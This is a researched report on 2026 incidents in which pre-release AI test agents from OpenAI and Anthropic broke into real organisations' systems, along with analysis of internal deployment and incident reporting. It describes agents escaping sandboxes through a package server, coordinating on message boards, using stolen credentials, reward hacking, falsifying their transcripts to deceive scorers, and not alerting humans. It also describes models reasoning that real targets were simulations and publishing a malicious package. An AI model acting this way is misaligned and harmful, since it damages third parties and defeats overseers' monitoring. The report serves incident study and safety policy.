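# Cyber intrusions by pre-release AI models, internal-use risk and the duty to report

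## Pre-release models, internal use and kinds of incident

Developers usually work with an artificial intelligence (AI) model for weeks or months before anyone outside the company can. During that time the model may write code, browse the web and, in tests of how dangerous it is, attack practice targets. In 2026 several developers disclosed that models under test or in internal use, some of them never released, had broken into other organisations' computer systems. In the best-known case, in July, test agents at OpenAI got into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. These intrusions have drawn attention to the risks models pose before release and to the laws on when, to whom and how fast developers must report incidents.

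A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time; each law sets its own threshold, usually in the computing power used in training. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a browser, over many steps without a human approving each one. A breach is access to a computer system without its owner's permission. In the 2026 cases, the owner was often a third party, meaning an organisation or person that was neither the developer nor its customer and had not agreed to the test. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the situation to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who were not even passengers.

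### From training to release

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text and other data, then post-train it to follow instructions and decline certain requests. Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, often with access to a computer, and the developer adjusts the weights based on the score for each attempt.

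A model acts on machines well before it is finished, and sometimes goes beyond what it is allowed to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model tried to get round network restrictions and download data that would shortcut its task in about 0.05% of training episodes, and succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. Anthropic's reviewers sampled several hundred thousand transcripts, which at that rate would include a few dozen successes. In every instance the reviewers saw, the model used the access only for the task at hand.

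Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers run them on snapshots, which are copies of the model saved during development, and on variants such as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to external groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattack and loss of control.

Staff start using the model before all this is finished. With earlier models, Anthropic let employees use a snapshot once the checks made during training looked good enough. For Mythos Preview it added a 24-hour hold, its first such hold. A team drawn from alignment (the work of making a model behave as its developer intends), interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and security ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. One check replayed a week of real coding requests from inside the company.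 The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic later judged that the hold had missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only during monitored internal use. Bad behaviour that is rare and tends to appear in very long sessions takes many sessions to find, more than a small group of testers could run in one day. Internal use therefore served as a further test, which the company ran on its own live systems.

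Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, and made it available only to a limited set of cybersecurity partners. The internal period has varied for other models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. It gives three weeks for GPT-5, but that is how long an outside evaluator, METR, had the model, and OpenAI may well have had it for longer. An earlier AI Frontiers essay, *The Hidden AI Frontier*, gives a period of months for each of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Delaney and colleagues think the period has shortened since GPT-4. They may be right, but companies often do not publish the dates, and three models are weak evidence of a trend.

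Safety testing accounts for some of the delay before release. Another reason is that developers find their strongest models useful in their own work. By June 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's code, Transformer reports, and the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to grow more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since a release would also help competitors. Developers sometimes hold a model back because of what it can do. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, a skill as useful to attackers as to defenders.

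The version of a model that employees use can differ considerably from the one customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026) compare the two in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Customers reach a model through a metered and logged interface with filters. Employees may have a version that complies with any request, may rewrite its standing instructions, and may let it change experimental code, launch training runs or direct other models. The public can learn about a released model from user complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage, but learns about an internal one only what the company chooses to tell.

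The terms for unreleased models are not settled. A pre-release model is one that its developer has trained but not yet made available to customers or the public. An internal-only model is one that its developer never intends to release, such as a research prototype. Outsiders cannot always tell which kind a developer is describing. For example, on 21 July OpenAI (2026) attributed the Hugging Face breach in part to a "pre-release model", and a week later it explained that the model was an internal-only prototype.

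Internal use, or internal deployment, is any use of a model by its own developer, including testing, research, coding and training runs. Some writers define it more narrowly. Kwon and Casper count only systems that already do productive work inside the company, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) limits the term to models that carry out privileged tasks within a lab. Delaney and colleagues include models already available to the public if staff run them with wider access or weaker filters. A hacking test of an unfinished prototype is internal use in the broad sense but arguably not in the narrower ones, so a rule about "internal deployment" may or may not cover it.

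### Why tests switch safeguards off, and what the sandbox is for

Released models come with safeguards. They are trained to refuse harmful requests, and separate programs called classifiers monitor the traffic and block some of what gets through. If a tester asks such a model to break into a practice server and it refuses, the tester learns that the refusal worked for that wording on that day, but not whether the model could have broken in. That ability matters because refusals can fail. A user may find a wording that gets past them, and someone who steals the model's weights can remove them with further training.

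Developers therefore test models with reduced safeguards, weakening or switching off the refusals and filters of the public version. OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, without its production classifiers to estimate the most the model could do and decide what protection a released version would need. The practice extends beyond hacking. In a virology trial cited by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic used a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos Preview and compared people who used it with others who had an older model or no AI.

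The argument for testing models without their safeguards seems right to me, because a developer that never does so is guessing about how the safeguarded model will behave. But these tests remove a layer of defence just when the model has been asked to attack something, so much more depends on the containment around it.

A sandbox is a computing environment that should keep whatever runs inside it from reaching other systems. In a hacking test, the sandbox holds the agent's working computer and the practice targets, and nothing the agent does there, however destructive, should affect anything outside. This takes at least two boundaries, one between the agent's computer and the machine that hosts it, and one between that machine and the wider network. Few sandboxes are sealed completely, because many tasks need something from outside, and each opening is another place where containment can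 fail. OpenAI, for example, gave its test agents no direct internet access but let them install software packages through an intermediary server inside the company.

An escape from a sandbox is also less serious than it sounds. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of its sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, using the open internet. But the computer it controlled was separate from the one that held its weights, and Anthropic points out that the model showed no ability to reach those weights, which it would need to run independently of the company.

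Loss of control is the stronger term, used when a model acts outside its developer's direction and the developer cannot promptly stop it. The term does not apply if staff notice an escaped agent and shut it down within minutes. It is less clear whether the term applies when an agent goes unnoticed for days, because the developer may have been able to shut the agent down the whole time but not known there was a reason to.

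### Intruder, tool or stolen goods

A model can be involved in a breach in three ways, illustrated here with invented examples. First, it can be the intruder, as when an agent told to pass a programming exam logs in to a university's server, without being told to, and copies the answers. Second, it can be a human intruder's tool, as when an employee with a grudge has the company's unreleased model write code to break into a former employer's payroll system. Third, it can be what someone steals or misuses, as when a contractor copies an unreleased model's weights to a drive and sells them. A model can also move from one role to another, as when the buyer of those weights uses it to attack a bank.

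Delaney and colleagues divide the risks slightly differently, into autonomous misbehaviour by the model and threats from insiders. For each they ask about means, motive and opportunity, all of which must be present for harm to occur. For a model acting on its own, means are its skills, and opportunity is the access it has and the gaps in monitoring. The evidence they want for motive is behavioural, such as how the model acts when a test gives it a chance to misbehave, or how often it games its scoring. For an insider, the means include whatever help the internal model gives beyond what a public one could. The scheme is useful because it shows that the two threats need different remedies, such as better training for the model and background checks for staff, neither of which would do much about the other threat.

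Delaney and colleagues say little about outside hackers because they think stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a public one. But according to Transformer, poor security at AI companies creates a real risk that hostile outsiders will get access to internal models. These positions are partly compatible, since theft could be equally hard in both cases but do more damage when the model is internal. Delaney and colleagues also expect internal models to become more attractive to thieves as the gap between internal and public capabilities widens.

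A model can intrude on a server without any hostile aim, and the lack of intent to harm makes little difference to the server's owner. OpenAI describes what its agents did in July as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluation.

### Security incidents, safety incidents and near misses

A security incident occurs when someone or something accesses a system without permission. Responders want to know which system it was, how the intruder got in, and what the intruder saw or took. A safety incident occurs when a model behaves dangerously, and investigating it means finding out what the model was trying to do, whether it would do it again, and what in its training contributed to the behavior.

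Either can happen without the other. The contractor who sells the weights causes a security incident even if the model does nothing. Conversely, when a researcher at Anthropic asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation job, it took down every similar job that other users were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. This was reckless and harmful, but it did not involve a break-in.

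The Hugging Face breach was both a security incident and an alignment incident. Hugging Face disclosed it as a security incident before OpenAI had connected its own agents with it. OpenAI's August summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, says that the models accessed third-party systems and that their actions "were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The accompanying technical report draws separate lessons for security and for alignment. It also says that OpenAI is still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and evaluation, which suggests that the company's process for handling misbehaving models was less settled than one would hope. Laws define their own categories, such as the "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53 and the "serious incident" in the EU AI Act, and an event can be serious in the ordinary sense without meeting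 either definition.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The requested sandbox escape at Anthropic resembles one. After doing what the simulated user asked, the model also posted details of its method, unasked, on several obscure but public websites, where an attacker might have found them. Anthropic reports no harm from it. Careful people can disagree about whether such an event counts as a near miss, because that depends on what might have followed. Near misses are still worth recording because they happen earlier than disasters and do less harm. In its August report, OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

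### Concern before 2026

There had been earlier warnings. According to Delaney and colleagues, sixteen companies promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. The first long treatment of the subject was *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer on the governance of internal deployment that the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published on 17 April 2025. It called the governance of advanced systems inside the companies that build them a "critical blind spot". Its main concerns were that a company might put a misaligned system to work on AI research and lose control of it through that work, or might use its private systems to gather power that nobody outside can see or check.

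Lawmakers were slower to address the internal use of AI models. Kwon and Casper trace this to habits from product regulation, which assumes that risk begins with outside users and imposes duties when a product enters the market. The break-ins of 2026 did not fit that assumption, and they did not quite match the scenarios of 2025 either. They began in training and test environments and reached organisations that had no part in the training or testing.

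## OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

The Hugging Face breach began with a hacking test that OpenAI restarted on 7 July 2026. Within a week, agents from that test had left their sandboxes, taken over parts of Hugging Face's production systems (the machines that run its live service) and copied private code and data. Neither company knew where the intrusion had come from until 20 July.

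Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August, OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second is by three outside researchers, two from the evaluator METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, who studied what the agents did and wrote. They had not seen OpenAI's report when they published, though OpenAI had read theirs. Both accounts depend on records that OpenAI supplied.

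### The test and the two models

In ExploitGym, an agent receives a piece of software with a known flaw and must turn the flaw into a working attack. The agent proves its success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the software's defences should protect. Under the instructions, the agent could use only the flaw named in the task, and any other route would count as a failure. A paper describing the test had been public since 11 May, according to the blogger Simon Willison. The agents' reading of it later badly misled them.

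Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw is real but does not lead to the flag. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's developers that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible for this reason. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own runs. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another in July.

An internal-only research model carried out most of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to it. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and says that only a few staff used it. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. As far as Wijk and colleagues could learn, it was neither a helpful-only model nor one deliberately built to display dangerous behaviour.

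Nearly all the other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already available to the public, with its classifiers off and other safeguards reduced. These agents had a smaller part in the breach, but one repeated the attack on another Hugging Face machine, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. The breach therefore also involved a released model, at least once its classifiers were off and other agents had shared their methods.

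The agents escaped containment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package server, the internal OpenAI machine from which they installed software, and using it to reach the internet.

### Warning signs from April to early July

OpenAI traces the first sign of trouble to 20 April, when an agent wrote a file of its own to the package server. The first escape attempt OpenAI describes came on 8 May, during training. The company had unintentionally given an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive without internet access. The agent worked for a long time and tried to reach the internet through the package server, but failed.

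On 12 May another agent, which needed a missing protein database, left a note on the server asking any agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board for agents that were supposed to work alone. By 26 May some of them had got online. That day they also wrote files to Hugging Face, using access keys that the site's users had left exposed on the internet. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity to the July intrusion. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission.

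On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised the next alarm when it detected scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server to post messages to each other and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run could continue. By then the agents had held administrator rights over the package server for a day, and they kept them for another week.

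Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server and brought it down. The staff who investigated the outage discovered the intrusion, took the server offline and rebuilt it. They fixed the flaws they knew about and reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes the software. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

### The intrusion of 8 to 13 July

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new round, some with enough computing budget to run for days. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public website. By that afternoon they were leaving messages on the rebuilt server.

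The most important message board began at about 23:00 UTC, when an agent stuck on an impossible task asked others for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon organised themselves. One with an unusually large budget handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents developed rules about who could change shared files. After one of them accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Agents running low on budget volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, sometimes after others pressured them. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably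 have missed. They are less sure how much the coordination helped overall, because the group never found a general way to fool the test's scoring during the period studied.

On 9 July, agents took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for work on the open internet. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working sets of Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose internal data, including credentials for the production systems. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on a production machine.

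About 700 agents took part in the attack, including hundreds that dropped other projects to join. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on a single machine to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines that work as one system) in less than 13 hours.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including all of the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect an outside process ended the runs. Activity had therefore already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

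Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruder between 9 and 13 July, in a timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Not every action was an attack on Hugging Face's own machines, because the company drew on logs from an outside computer that the agents had used and began its count two days before they entered its production systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the actions down by day and attributes 3,779 on 9 July to the sandbox escape and the setting up of remote control. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677.

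### What the agents reached

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and gained full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts, databases and staff messaging system, along with dozens of access keys for other companies' services. One agent modified a private code repository and proposed the change for adoption, but the change never went into the live product.

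This list, from OpenAI's August report, is longer than the one Hugging Face gave at first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still working out whether the intruder had reached any customer or partner data. According to OpenAI's report, the agents downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a Hugging Face user's account. The file contained material from CyberGym, a hacking test similar to ExploitGym. The agents also copied some private data, part of it encrypted, into public repositories.

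Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with the public models, datasets or applications on its site. This probably limited the harm more than anything else, because people download those files and run them on their own systems. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

Several third parties were also involved. The agents used exposed credentials to enter an account at a storage service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1", and they kept stolen credentials and attack code there from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI found no effect on the service beyond the use of that account. Agents also gained full control of the Modal customer's application environment, though Modal says that its platform "and isolation were not compromised in any way". They also picked up credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed.

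### Disclosure, attribution and response

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but not whose system it was. It had already reported the matter to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The defenders also used AI, but the first model they tried, from a leading American developer, had restrictions on hacking that the attacking agents did not. Those restrictions hindered their work, Fortune (2026) reports, so they switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

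OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving the package server. The alert came from agents in the hacking tests that were now breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, where they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. Some of these agents ran on a different internal-only model, from the same family as Astra, the company's next release. They had found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package server.

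Staff began to stop the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files at Organization 1 and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's server. The two companies had been investigating the same intrusion, as OpenAI said publicly on 21 July. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act determine whether OpenAI also had to tell a regulator.

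OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and cut off most of the research systems' access to the internet. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using the internal-only model's family was shut down and the weights were locked away. On 29 July they found one more version still in light use and shut it down. Staff took hours to stop the agents in the test but nine days to find every running copy of the model family. That delay would matter a great deal if a future model were trying to stay in operation.

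Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. But ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that on 25 July he called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for the details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins was harsher, saying in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the July announcement was public relations first and an admission of fault second. His criticism applies less to the August report, which includes much that embarrasses OpenAI, such as the decision to let the June test continue.

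### What the agents were after

Hugging Face concluded that the intruder was trying to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI similarly says the agents were looking for answers online instead of doing the task. It calls this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because the published paper had led them to expect a second check. They expected an automated scorer to read each agent's transcript, the record of its actions, and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. The agents spent days trying to get past this check, but OpenAI was not running one, so they could have had perfect scores before they attacked anyone.

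On this account, Hugging Face was a target mainly because it might hold records of earlier test runs, which could show how the scoring worked. The investigators had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 appeared interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or earlier runs. The primary motive appeared to be the scorer for roughly 60% of the agents and solutions or earlier runs for roughly 30%.

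Those numbers are weak evidence on their own, because the investigators did not check the labels carefully and the motives overlap. A record of an earlier run, for example, could contain both a solution and clues about scoring. But the investigators' explanation fits the rest of the evidence better than theft of answers does. An agent that can already calculate the flag has little use for a stolen copy, but it has good reason to find out how an examiner works if it expects one to read its transcript. Many agents had no clear plan and just hoped to find something useful.

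Many agents also seem to have acted to help the group. They shared discoveries that were of no use for their own tasks, and some described this as altruism. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and believes the habit carried over to settings where the tool was switched off. Cooperation is normally desirable in an agent, but here it spread the attack.

### Knowledge of the limits, and the few that held back

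A model's chain of thought, the text it generates while working through a problem, is useful evidence about an agent's behaviour but an imperfect guide to its causes. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues sampled, agents often wrote that they were doing something their task did not allow. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and gave this reason for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it."

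The investigators found no case of an agent concluding that hacking Hugging Face was a legitimate part of the test. They searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this question, so they can show that awareness that it was not legitimate was common, but not how common. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it.

A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out completely. Another had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It refrained on ethical grounds but went on using other stolen credentials. A third had found a way to send email and asked on the board whether it could write to a researcher for access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means tricking a person into giving access, and the first one complied. The agents evidently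 had some sense of ethical limits but applied it very unevenly, since they ruled out the email while taking part in a large break-in.

No agent told a human. Across about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents wrote that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to do it, although they did not look for one. Developers could easily fix part of this by giving every test agent an obvious way to raise an alarm, but agents might not use it.

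### False records

The agents expected an examiner to read their transcripts, so they put a lot of work into falsifying them. They developed ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one the machine ran, or output that no command had produced. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain clear examples. All the examples the investigators found were small trials, such as printing a test word. Agents also tried to delete earlier entries, apparently without success.

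The agents were almost always trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. The clearest exceptions involved Hugging Face's staff. For example, the agent that proposed a change to a private code repository described it as harmless diagnostics. Agents also frequently tried to bypass automated security checks at both companies.

The two August reports are hard to reconcile on one point. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues say that the transcripts OpenAI gave them contain falsified output. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI means only that agents failed to alter entries after the fact. This matters because a developer investigating a misbehaving model starts from this kind of record. The investigators also concede that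 they might have missed a sufficiently good forgery.

### Why the warnings did not stop the agents

OpenAI had at least three chances to anticipate the break-in. In May, a team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. In June, responders saw the board again and let the test continue. In July, staff found that agents had taken over the package server and repaired it in two days. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not know about the board at that point, or did not understand what communication between the agents meant.

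Each time, the company dealt with the immediate technical problem. Repairing a faulty server is the right response, but it does not change a model that has learned to look for faults. The model that drove the July attack had been in training while agents were using the earlier board and going online. After the restart, new agents built another board within about a day.

Training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that such cheating had become more frequent during the training runs behind the incident. In one of those runs, agents also probed their surroundings increasingly often, and their sharing of information through unauthorised channels became more serious.

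OpenAI accepts that the breach was a failure of alignment as well as security, and plans to change how it trains and tests models and to strengthen its sandboxes. But it also describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that arose from an unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. This is hard to accept because, by OpenAI's own timeline, the same three elements had already combined on a smaller scale in May, when agents kept trying to complete impossible tasks and started leaving notes for one another.

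Before the breach, OpenAI monitored chains of thought mainly when staff used models for coding, and less in research work such as these tests. It has since extended the monitoring to training and evaluation. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing, but the claim concerns a system that OpenAI improved after learning what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June someone received one and left the test running. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

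OpenAI also claims that its ordinary product safeguards would have helped. In early experiments, giving a model the instructions and software that customers' agents use cut its tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results suggest that some protections could stay on during hacking tests, because telling an agent to stay within bounds need not stop it from attacking the practice target. This doesn't apply to the filters on hacking requests, which would have flagged the ExploitGym work itself.

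### How far the outside investigation can be trusted

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the text. It limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to thirty, and the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

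They defend the arrangement as a strong precedent and describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming, but they also acknowledge that it put them under pressure. They knew that a report companies found too unpleasant might discourage others from inviting outsiders in, and they say this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their findings. An investigator with legal powers would not have faced this pressure, because its access would not have depended on an invitation.

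The investigators' access improved over time. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. Later checks of who had written a sample of messages showed that these transcripts covered only around 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. The investigators pressed for more, and on the third visit they received a set that they believe captures a bit over 90% of the activity on the main board. They learned only then that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, which was one of the investigation's most important findings.

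The investigators could not question the internal-only model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. Many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), too much for the investigators to read in full, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One summarised the deceptive code change at Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the first may have been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

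Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. They checked what they could by hand. The basic facts of the break-in are the best established, because Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from its own investigation and OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. The counts of agents and messages come from searches of nearly complete records. The judgements about motive and deception are less certain, and if the analysing model was biased in the way the investigators fear, the agents behaved worse than the report describes.

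The investigators were not asked to examine the May warnings, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or how well the company responded. OpenAI's account is the only public explanation of why staff let the tests continue.

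## Anthropic, Meta and Google models breach companies during tests

After OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing past hacking tests of its Claude models on 23 July. It saw signs that some models had reached the internet and stopped all such tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. It notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July.

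The review covered 141,006 test runs. Six of them led to breaches, four at the same company. The earliest was in April, so some of the activity had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach before publishing had not detected the activity either.

The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal research model. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic did not intend the research model for general release. The other two are production models, but the breaches happened in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before a release.

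### How the models reached the internet

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to retrieve hidden information, the flag. Anthropic ran its models in environments built by Irregular, a testing company based in Tel Aviv.

Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, machines that the models could use were connected to the internet. Neither company knew this until the July review. Unlike OpenAI's agents in July, these models did not have to break out to reach the internet.

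The instructions also set no limits on where to look for the flag. Anthropic thinks the models probably would not have gone online if the instructions had specified which systems they could attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring used on the public versions. But they kept their safety training, so they were not helpful-only models.

### What the three models did

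In the most damaging case, a fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real one. In four runs, Opus 4.7 got stuck on its practice target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic reported in a September alignment assessment of the incidents that, in the most aggressive run, the model downloaded all the users' email addresses, collected chat histories and deleted a user's account. Anthropic had mentioned the data in its July disclosure, but not the deletion.

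Mythos 5 was attacking a fictional company whose staff tried to install a software package that did not yet exist. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the company to install it. It spent most of the run trying to get a PyPI account. It looked for a phone number to register with, failed to find money to pay for one, and eventually got the account using a free email service.

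PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed and run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database.

The test environment automatically shut down the internal research model's practice target after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model scanned roughly 9,000 other machines and broke into one company's application, where it downloaded files and left a script for remote control. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.

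### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test. Anthropic argued that the models had done what the exercise asked while holding a false but arguably reasonable belief about where they were. It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

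Even the July disclosure contained evidence against this view. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote that the system was real, but it never stopped at that point. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. When security scanners began to install the package, it described them as scripted actors.

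By September, Anthropic had changed its view, conceding that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now attributed their behaviour to two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when that could cause harm.

The researchers reached this view partly by restarting a model from a chosen point in a transcript, changing its input and recording what it did next. They also interrupted the models with questions and gave single pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the same model.

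Fresh copies of Mythos 5 classified 79% of the outputs from its run as signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly described the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the real internet but rarely did so while working on a task.

Another experiment suggests that recognizing the target might be real would not have been enough to stop Mythos 5. The researchers replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to the malicious package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, as often as before. It abandoned its original route to publishing the package only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet.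 Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

It is harder to say whether the model was deceiving anyone. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of being misleading. But the model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told its reply was a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools that try to read a model's internal state also gave weak hints of doubts it had not written down, though Anthropic calls those hints inconclusive.

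The replays also make the research model's decision to stop seem less reassuring. When the model was restarted from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. It might have stopped later in the others, but its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

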